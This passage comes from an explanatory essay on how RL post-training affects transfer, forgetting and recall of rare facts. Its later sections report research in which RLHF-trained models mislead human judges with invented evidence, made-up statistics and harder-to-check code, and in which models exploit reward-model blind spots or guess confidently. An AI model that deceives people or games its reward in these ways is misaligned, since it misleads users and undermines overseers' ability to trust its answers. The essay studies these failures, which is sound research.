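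| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0% → 66.3% | 77.1% → 75.9% |

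One likely reason is that Qwen had only been through pretraining. RL on maths can teach such a model to finish its answer and present it clearly, which would raise its scores in many subjects. Gemma could already do this, so it had less to gain. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma also improved a lot on CoQA and tool use.

Developers usually apply RL to a model that has already had some post-training, so Gemma's results are probably more representative of deployed chatbots. It got worse on 10 of the 14 tests outside maths, mostly by less than five points. Its gains in maths were also small, with its MATH500 score rising only from 80.9% to 82.9%.

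A larger model doesn't necessarily transfer its gains to other domains better. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 maths problems, repeating each setup three times. The models improved on other maths tests, but their programming and science scores barely changed. Larger models got worse at logic puzzles, most noticeably the models with 14 billion parameters. Some of the models had only been pretrained and others had already been post-trained, so starting from a pretrained model doesn't guarantee the broad gains that Huan and colleagues found.

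### Why RL usually forgets less than supervised training

In both studies that compared supervised fine-tuning with RL, the models given supervised fine-tuning did badly. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma both scored 0.0% on HaluEval and on a set of science questions after this training. Scores of exactly zero suggest that the models had stopped giving answers in a form the tests could grade, so the scores would overstate how much knowledge the models lost. But RL also did less damage than supervised fine-tuning in other experiments.

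In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use. They tried dozens of settings for both RL and supervised fine-tuning, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL had no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the model's outputs from moving far from the original model's. As the RL models got better at the new task, their average score on six tests of earlier abilities barely changed. The supervised models' average fell, most steeply after training on maths.

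Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to whose answers the model learns from. RL reinforces good answers that the model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning can push it towards answers it would almost never have given. Suppose a question has three acceptable answers, and the examples for supervised training always use the one the model gives least often:

| Answer | Before | After ideal RL | After imitating the examples |
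|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| B (right) | 15% | 19% | 0% |
| C (right) | 5% | 6% | 100% |
| Wrong | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods produce a model that is always right, but RL changes the model's behavior much less. The KL between the new model and the original, the measure used in the KL penalty, is about 0.22 after RL and 3.0 after imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, RL converges to the always-right model with the lowest KL from the original.

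They also found that the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across their language models and 96% in a small image experiment, where the KL in the reverse direction predicted almost as well. A developer could therefore get some warning of forgetting without first listing every subject at risk. But the KL predicts an average over familiar tests, so the developer can't use it to identify which subject has got worse.

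Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model only on its right answers preserved its earlier abilities about as well as training it on both right and wrong ones, provided the answers were freshly generated. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL method than GRPO, resisted forgetting as well as those trained with GRPO, which suggests that fresh answers matter more than the details of the algorithm. A model trained only on answers it had generated before training forgot a great deal. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce the forgetting.

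The severe forgetting counts slightly against the KL explanation, because a model's own initial answers should be close to what it already tends to produce. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set of answers still moves the model too far from its original behavior. The image experiment supported the KL explanation more strongly. Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised examples that kept the KL as low as possible, and training on them caused even less forgetting than RL.

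RL also seems to change a model's internal workings less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two methods on science questions by looking at circuits, groups of components that work together on a task. RL preserved more of the original model's circuits but learned the new task more slowly. A model that has learned less might forget less for that reason alone, so Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison at equal performance on the new task is useful.

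The effect of supervised training also depends on which model writes the examples. In Cheng and colleagues' explanation of transfer, RL can reinforce any strategy that works, but supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in its examples. Their examples came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why supervised training did more widespread damage to Gemma than to the smaller Qwen model.

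### RL can still cause large losses that averages hide

Most of the evidence that RL causes little forgetting comes from average scores, which can stay flat while one ability declines sharply. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this with Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images. After RL on questions about pictures from medical books, the smallest model answered 99.8% of such questions correctly, but its score for counting objects fell by 67% of its starting value. Across their experiments, gains on science and reasoning tests kept the averages roughly flat.

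Kumar and colleagues report the average of a model's few worst score changes, because an overall average can hide losses on individual tests. Suppose scores on four tests change by +15%, +10%, +5% and −30%. The overall average is zero, but the average of the worst two changes is −12.5%.

Language models without image input forgot far less in the same study, so the 67% loss is a poor estimate of what RL does to an ordinary chatbot. But the study still weakens the argument that an unchanged average means a model has kept its abilities. Kumar and colleagues also cite Luo and colleagues, who argue that earlier, more reassuring studies trained models on tasks that pretraining had largely covered. Results might differ for a subject that was rare in pretraining.

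A standard KL penalty, which compares the models only on the training prompts, didn't reliably prevent the damage. The worst loss with the penalty was still 36%.

Kumar and colleagues developed an alternative that doesn't require a list of subjects to protect. Before RL, they give the original model sequences of random tokens and record what it predicts will come next. During RL, they penalise the model for changing those predictions. With this method, the worst loss in each of the nine combinations of model size and training domain was between 0.1% and 9.1%, while every standard method they tested led to a loss of at least 36% in at least one combination.

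They also tried the same penalty with real examples covering five broad abilities. The resulting model kept its ability to read text in images, which the examples covered, but lost some of its understanding of diagrams, which they didn't. On six additional tests, its worst loss was 29.9%, compared with 7.4% with random tokens. A developer trying to protect rare topics has the same problem, because any list of examples will leave out most of those topics. But the theory behind the method implies that random tokens can't fully protect abilities that closely resemble the one being trained, since the two may require conflicting changes to the model.

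RL can also cause forgetting within the subject it trains. Shen, Milani and colleagues studied this in maths, programming and logic puzzles in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026). For each problem, they measured how far the model's pass rate rose from its starting level to its peak, and how far it had fallen from that peak by the end of training. The net gain is the rise minus the fall.

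To test whether the order of training causes some of the loss, researchers collected successful answers from RL runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. In one programming experiment, problems trained in the original order gained an average of 41.8 points at their best, but lost 12.4 of those points by the end. With shuffling, the best gain was smaller, at 37.5 points, but only 4.3 points were lost, so the final gain was 3.8 points higher than with the original order.

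The order of training matters in RL because problems the model has mastered stop contributing to updates, so nothing directly prevents later training from undoing the progress. If the model starts getting such a problem wrong again, the problem can contribute to updates again and correct the decline, but a topic with no training prompts never gets this correction.

Shen and colleagues reduced forgetting by saving successful answers and mixing them into later training. Models trained this way matched or beat models trained with ordinary RL when given a single attempt, and they solved substantially more problems when given many attempts. But the method protects only subjects that RL has already covered.

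### What predicts transfer?

Similar reasoning helps to some extent. Hu and colleagues had a language model solve 1,470 test problems, then labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, checking, calculation and so on. They compared domains with a measure called Jeffreys divergence:

J(p, q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of each kind of step in the two domains, and a score of 0 means the shares are identical. Maths and programming scored 0.18, maths and knowledge 0.29, and programming and knowledge 0.69. This fits the finding that training on maths helped programming but not knowledge.

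The divergence between two subjects is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge training helped maths but maths training harmed knowledge. The average divergence between different knowledge tests was 0.19, almost the same as between maths and programming, yet knowledge training lowered scores on those tests. Two subjects can use similar steps but depend on different facts. For example, a model can learn how to work through legal questions and still get a small island state's fishing law wrong.

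The opposite results for Qwen and Gemma show that the starting model matters at least as much. None of these studies offers a reliable way to predict from the starting model which subjects will improve. It helps to check first whether the model already gives answers in the required form. If it doesn't, large gains across many subjects may come mostly from learning to format answers correctly.

A broader mix of prompts can help, but not consistently. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 maths problems they had used for Qwen. The mixture gave higher scores than maths alone on 15 of 18 tests. One programming score rose from 23.6% to 30.2%, and the score on AIME 2024, a maths test, rose from 33.1% to 46.2%. The model was still worse than before RL at using tools, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, none of which the extra problems covered.

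Hu and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained their small DeepSeek model on 13,333 problems from each of their three domains. They report that it did better overall than their single-domain models. Compared with the starting model, however, it gained 1.91 points in programming but lost 2.17 in knowledge and 3.62 in maths. Most of the maths loss came from MATH-500, where it scored 66.0%, down from 84.2%. Two of their maths-only models, each trained for one pass, scored 87.1% and 72.6% on that test, so something other than mixing domains may have affected the result. Tan and colleagues note that earlier studies of mixed training also found both helpful and harmful effects among maths, programming and logic.

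None of these mixing experiments varied the human language of the prompts, so we can't tell from them whether training mostly in English helps or harms answers in Portuguese or Welsh.

A developer may not need many different prompts to train on an additional subject. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of maths training fixed while repeating a smaller set of problems more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly harm performance on new problems, but with 100 repetitions the model overfit and did worse on them. The problems all drew on related mathematical skills, so the result may not hold for a subject made up of separate facts.

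## Was the gap already there before reinforcement learning?

Much of the gap was there before RL. Language models trained without RL already do worse on subjects that people rarely write about. Recent tests suggest that the largest models store most rare facts, at least those in Wikipedia, but often fail to recall them when asked. RL on factual questions can improve recall. Training on fairly common questions seems to help with less common ones too, although it has done very little for the hardest questions.

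Researchers were already linking the gap to pretraining in 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that year that models answered a question more accurately when more of their pretraining documents mentioned the person or thing it was about. Some of the models they tested, such as BLOOM, had only been pretrained, so RL can't have caused the pattern. Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found in the same year that models reliably remembered facts only about popular subjects and needed to look up text about the rest. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues extended the idea from facts to skills. They argued that a model trained to predict text does better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter, such as decoding a simple cipher.

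### Predicting recall from size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with about 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. They multiplied the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

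They fitted this formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (Smith and colleagues don't state the unit for P, but if it were a plain count, the formula would give every model a nearly perfect score.)

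For a model with 70 billion parameters, size contributes 1.48 × 1.845, or about 2.73. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, which adds 0.46 × 6.09, or 2.80. Subtracting 5.19 leaves 0.34, which σ converts to a score of 0.58. For the same model, rural school dropout adds 0.69 instead of 2.80, so the total is −1.77 and the score is 0.15.

The formula also implies that if one topic has a tenth as many works as another, a model needs to be about twice as large to get the same score on it. Some topics are thousands of times rarer than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. By either figure, making models bigger is a very expensive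 way to improve them on rare topics.

Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. More training text about a fact strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less interference. Quadrupling the number of dimensions for storing facts roughly halves the interference. They present this explanation as the motivation for the formula and don't claim to have derived the formula from it.

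The references that larger models got right were also to less famous papers within each topic. The median paper among these correct references had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

Size explains 42% of the variation in scores and topic another 18%, which leaves about 40% unexplained. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.61 and 0.45 on the same topics. Post-training might explain part of that difference, but the study doesn't test this.

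The number of works is also an imperfect measure of rarity. A topic with only 32 works offers far fewer correct references to choose from, so it might be harder even for a model that had read every one of them. And academic references are an unusual kind of fact. (Smith co-founded the company behind the reference checker, but when the other authors compared it with human reviewers, it never accepted a reference that the reviewers had judged fake.)

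These scores mostly come from finished models, so they alone can't show when the gap appeared. But together with the earlier results from models that had only been pretrained, they make it very likely that a large part of the gap existed before RL training.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

When a model gets a question wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases by testing 13 models, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

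They test whether a model stores a fact, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer and asking it to continue. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence of the passage. The passage resembles what the model read in pretraining, so it should make the fact as easy as possible to retrieve. They count the fact as stored if the model usually succeeds in either version.

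The recall test leaves out the passage. The model must say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, with each question worded two ways. To pass, it must answer each of the four versions correctly in more than half of its attempts.

The strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Making models larger mainly helped with storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors came from facts they had stored but couldn't recall.

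Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

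Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model stores and can recall without thinking roughly 84% of the facts from popular pages and 60% of those from rare ones. Only three or four points of that 24-point difference come from storage, and the rest comes from recall. Calderon and colleagues report that the gap in recall often exceeds 25 points in the strongest models.

I expect the definitions of storage and recall to exaggerate this contrast, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. Suppose the tests are independent, and a model has a 96% chance of passing each one for a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one. It would store over 98% of both kinds of fact, but recall 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones. A seven-point difference on each test would become a 22-point difference in recall.

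Real tests on the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller than that. The recall problem also persists on easier questions. When Calderon and colleagues looked only at questions that followed the order of the original text, GPT-5 still missed about 17% of the facts it had stored, and it missed 26% of the reversed questions. Reversed questions were generally no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so the models seem to have learned the connection in both directions but to have trouble producing it in one.

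Another limit is that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. A model could store nearly everything in Wikipedia and still have no information about a small island state's current fishing quotas if Wikipedia doesn't cover them.

### Does thinking close the gap?

Thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. None of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps the model find facts it already has. Thinking helped more with rare facts than with popular ones, which is why the gap in the table shrinks from about 21 points to 12.5.

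Models usually learn to think at length through RL, mostly on maths and programming. So RL on subjects unrelated to a rare fact might make the fact easier to recall.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same models. On PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 answered 43.0% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, answered 51.3%. When both models were told to go through related people, places and facts before answering, both scored 56.9%. This suggests that the chat version already had much of the knowledge but needed the instruction to recall it as well as the reasoning version did.

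Zhang and colleagues point out that these pairs differ in more than RL. Thinking also doesn't always help. When Smith and colleagues asked Qwen3 models for academic references, thinking lowered the score from 0.23 to 0.17 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 0.29 to 0.21 for the 32-billion-parameter model. It raised the smallest model's score, but only from 0.05 to 0.11. A citation contains many exact details, and thinking about related topics may not help a model recall them much.

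Weakness on rare topics is therefore partly a post-training problem. If a model hasn't stored a fact, the developer needs to change the pretraining by adding more text about it or using a larger model. If the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it, training that improves recall may fix the problem.

But even if post-training can fix a problem, it may not have caused it. If a model sees a rare fact in only one or two contexts during pretraining, it may store the fact in a way that depends on the surrounding words. Calderon and colleagues didn't compare checkpoints from before and after RL, so we can't tell from their results whether RL narrowed the recall gap, widened it, or left it unchanged.

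### Using RL to improve recall

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL can improve recall directly. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning first. A larger model compared each answer with a reference and scored it 1 or 0. They also removed any test question about the same fact as a training question, so a model couldn't do better just by memorizing the training answers.

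| Questions used for training and testing | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA (famous and little-known subjects) | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA (very hard questions) | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

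On average, accuracy rose by 27% of its starting value. Without SimpleQA, where scores barely moved, the average is about 36%.

Some of the improvement probably comes from answers becoming easier to mark after RL. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it. The people accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a rise of eight. The model that did the marking accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14. The model never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected fewer right ones after RL. I wouldn't use such a small sample to correct the figures in the table, but it suggests that recall improved by less than they imply.

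The gains also depended heavily on whether the model could already answer a question some of the time. Before RL, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then looked at the questions where the model's most likely answer had been wrong. On Natural Questions, RL fixed about 52% of these when the right answer had appeared in 9–16 of the 128 samples, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared.

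This fits with RL moving probability towards facts the model already stores. One or two attempts after RL were about as successful as 16 or 32 before it. With 256 attempts, the two versions were much closer, so RL greatly improved pass@1 but did much less for sampling coverage.

### Which training questions helped most?

You might expect a model to learn most from questions it gets right about half the time. Yang and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by training separate models on equally large groups of questions:

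| Right answers in 128 attempts before RL | Share of the full improvement from training on this group alone |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions with no right answers made up only about 18% of the original training data. The percentages come from separate training runs, so they add up to more than 100%, and the 83% isn't this group's share of the total improvement. The result is still striking because these questions would seem to give RL almost nothing to reward.

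The reason is that a model can fail a question 128 times and still have a small chance of answering it correctly. If the right answer has a 0.2% chance of appearing on each attempt, there is a 77% chance that it won't appear in 128 attempts. Yang and colleagues' training goes through the data eight times and makes five attempts at each question each time. Those 40 attempts give about an 8% chance of at least one right answer. With 1,800 such questions, around 140 would produce a right answer during training, even if the model didn't improve in the meantime. RL can then strengthen those answers, and the model seems to get better at recall in general. Clay and colleagues' experiment with a film quotation, by contrast, had a single target and no other successes to learn from.

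This stops working on SimpleQA, where the models got only about 4–5% of questions right before RL. Yang and colleagues think right answers were too scarce for the models to learn from.

The gains also depend on good scoring. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only answers that matched the reference wording exactly, the gains on Natural Questions fell from 13–16 points to 1–4 points.

RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models on the correct answers, was also smallest on PopQA among the three datasets where RL worked. On Natural Questions, RL scored 10–17 points higher than fine-tuning. On PopQA, it scored less than two points higher in every model, and Qwen got 22.3% with RL and 22.1% with fine-tuning. PopQA questions ask for one property of one person or thing, such as someone's occupation, so both methods may have taught the models what kind of answer to give.

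### From common questions to rarer ones

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing how training on common questions affects accuracy on rarer ones. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, again after removing shared facts. Training Qwen on either TriviaQA or Natural Questions improved its accuracy on PopQA. It improved on every combination of training and test datasets that didn't involve SimpleQA. Llama and OLMo improved on almost all combinations, and the only consistent exception was testing on SimpleQA.

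The result for Natural Questions is especially relevant because the dataset consists of real Google searches. They aren't necessarily the most popular searches, but they are closer to a sample of user traffic than trivia questions are. Training on them didn't make models worse at PopQA overall, but as with Bhaskar and colleagues' results, a gain on famous subjects could hide a loss on obscure ones.

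Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained it on TriviaQA, let it reason before answering, and tested it on several question sets. A second model extracted the final answer from each response, so wordy responses could still be marked correct.

| Test | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
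|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% | 25% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% | 6% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% | 3% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% | under 1% |

The gains shrink as the questions get harder, and the gain on SimpleQA wasn't statistically significant. This pattern fits the claim that RL improves performance on popular topics and leaves it roughly unchanged on rare ones. But TriviaQA was the only set the model had trained on, so some of its larger gain may come from familiarity with the style of question. SimpleQA's questions were designed to be hard, which doesn't necessarily make them about rare topics.

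The gains were much bigger when answers had to match exactly. The score on Natural Questions went from 6.0% to 18.2%. Most of that increase must come from shorter, cleaner answers, since the more forgiving measure rose by only about four points.

Ma and Hewitt also looked for signs that earlier RL had neglected recall. They told four reasoning models to "think step-by-step", which should make no difference if a model already thinks as well as it can. The instruction raised scores on factual questions by 0.8 points on average, while three of the four models did slightly worse on maths. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the models had learned to reason well about maths from RL but had never had the same practice with facts. This is one of the few pieces of evidence that the choice of RL prompts leaves a weakness, but the effect is small. GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, also improved at maths,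 which doesn't fit their explanation.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from rare facts to common ones. They ran RL on PopQA facts that a model got wrong three times in a row and whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text. They then tested the model on facts that were common in the same text but that it had also failed to recall. The training and test questions asked about different kinds of property. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1% for one Qwen3 model and to 7.05% for a larger one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same facts raised it to less than 1%, so lucky answers on a second try can't explain much of the gain.

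Training on rare facts can therefore help with common ones. Continuing to learn from fresh answers also mattered. The smaller model reached just 3.4% when it learned only from answers it had generated before training. Nobody has yet run the same controlled experiment in the direction that matters most here, training on common facts and testing on rare ones.

### What this suggests about training on popular questions

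None of these studies compared RL on popular questions with RL on a more even mix. My best guess is that RL on popular factual questions would improve recall of both common and rare facts, but more for common ones.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on popular topics and 30% on rare ones before RL. RL then fixes 52% of its errors on popular topics, where the right answer to most of the missed questions was already fairly likely, but only 10% on rare topics, where the right answer hardly ever appeared. Accuracy rises to about 81% on popular topics and 37% on rare ones. RL would therefore widen the existing gap from 30 points to 44, even though the model improves on both.

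A more even set of prompts might not prevent this. The repair rates come from test questions about facts that weren't in the training data, and they depend on how easily the model could already produce the answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, PopQA had its own training run, with 5,000 questions compared with TriviaQA's 10,000. The gap between the two tests still grew by about five points in OLMo and Qwen, though it shrank by less than two in Llama. If the same thing happens in larger models, the popularity of the prompts isn't the main reason for a widening gap, and adding rare topics to training would only partly help.

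Popular questions could still be a poor choice for training if the model already answers most of them reliably, because they would then be like the group that produced only 31% of the full improvement. However, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall about 15% of the popular facts it had stored, and questions about those might be very useful for training.

This also counts against the common filter that keeps only questions a model gets right some of the time. The filter would remove the questions with no right answers in 128 attempts, which were the most useful group in Yang and colleagues' tests. I think many of these are worth keeping when the answers are short facts, because a failed attempt is only a few words long and takes little computing time. Keeping such questions would be much harder to justify for long maths problems, where each failed attempt can run to thousands of words.

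Popular requests are mostly for things other than facts, though, so a prompt set that matched user traffic would train a model more on other tasks than on recall. We can learn little from training on trivia about how training on those other tasks, such as writing cover letters, affects a model's recall of less common topics, such as Welsh history.

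## Why can a poor answer on a rare topic read as well as a good one?

Training a model on cover letters probably helps it write about Welsh history, though it may not help it recall that history. RL rewards the same habits on most chat prompts, such as answering the question first, dividing a long reply into sensible parts and sounding sure. But it rewards getting the date of a Welsh battle right only if the prompts include a question about it, and most sets of RL prompts don't.

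Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 chat prompts, and clear structure slightly raises the score on each. RL then has up to 20,000 chances to reinforce clear structure, but at most one to reinforce the date of the battle. Cheng and colleagues' theorem suggests that a habit reinforced so often could spread even to quite different questions. Recall can transfer too, as Yang and colleagues found when they trained models on trivia, but probably only for facts the model already stores.

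The essay *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* gives an example of how far a style can spread. It argues that preference training gave chatbots one relentless style, full of punchy lines and contrasts, and left ChatGPT struggling to write a poem that didn't rhyme. This is an opinion about older models, unsupported by measurements.

Researchers don't seem to have measured directly whether style spreads further than knowledge. Bhaskar and colleagues came fairly close. Their models' chat scores rose much more during RL than their PopQA scores, but the AI judge in the chat tests didn't score style separately from content.

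### Graders who can't check the facts

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn the same preference. This preference probably does more harm on rare topics, where graders have less knowledge to correct for it.

Suppose graders compare a right but hedged answer with a wrong but confident one, and choose the confident one unless they spot its error. If they spot 80% of errors on common topics and 20% on rare ones, they choose the wrong answer in 20% of comparisons on common topics and 80% on rare ones. A reward model trained on those choices would favour confident wrong answers on rare topics.

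The graders' ignorance would do less damage on its own. If they tossed a coin whenever they couldn't spot an error, the wrong answer would win only 40% of the comparisons on rare topics, and a reward model could still learn to prefer the right answer given enough comparisons.

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, argues that reward models have blind spots on rare inputs because they learn mostly from common ones, and that RL pushes models towards answers that exploit those blind spots. Liu derives an upper limit on a reward model's error on rare inputs. Part of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare training examples, so it is ten times as large with a hundredth as many examples. But Liu ran no experiments, and the actual errors could be smaller than the limit.

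### People accepted more wrong answers after RL

The best evidence that RL can make wrong answers more convincing comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question about a passage, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

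They tried two reward models for the passage questions, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, which imitated how their participants checked code.

Wen and colleagues then asked 35 people to judge answers to the passage questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The participants didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RL.

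| Task and source of reward | Rise in share of answers accepted | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely rose. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RL, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The participants also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on passages both times, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RL.

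Before RL, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. After RL, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, made-up statistics persuaded a participant to accept a wrong answer. The model's programs also became harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the participants wrote.

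When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from RL in general.

Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, so the participants were in a similar position to someone asking about an unfamiliar subject. A chatbot user often has no passage to check. But Wen and colleagues didn't compare common topics with rare ones. They also asked the model to argue for its answer, which gave it more opportunity to persuade than an ordinary factual question would. Their models are small and old by now, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current chatbots mislead people.

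### Why guessing pays

A model could avoid many persuasive errors by saying "I don't know", but common ways of scoring answers discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, and a reader who didn't know the birthday couldn't have told from any one of them that it was wrong.

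Errors like these begin in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know them. But suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the model has a chance p of being right:

Expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

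Score for "I don't know" = 0

If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", guessing is worthwhile even with a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. Many verifiable rewards in RL do the same.

If a wrong answer loses c points, the expected score for answering becomes p − c(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c).

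| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 80% | Expected score at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | −7.0 |

If a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points, a model that is 80% likely to be right on a common topic and 20% likely on a rare one should answer the common question and decline the rare one. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the required confidence in each question, so that the same rule applies to every model. (They give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) One test prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets a much harsher penalty of 100 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

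The same incentive operates during RL. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one lucky right guess, three wrong guesses and four replies of "I don't know". If only the right guess earns a point, the guesses average 0.25 and the "I don't know" replies score 0. The average across all eight is 0.125, so GRPO makes guessing more likely. If each wrong guess also loses a point, the guesses average −0.5 and the overall average falls to −0.25. The "I don't know" replies, still at 0, are now above average, so training favours abstaining.

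A penalty for wrong guesses is especially useful on topics where the model never guesses right. Without it, wrong guesses and "I don't know" all score 0, so the model learns nothing from these questions and keeps whatever habit it picked up elsewhere. The penalty makes wrong guesses score lower than "I don't know", so training on a question the model can't answer can still teach it to abstain.

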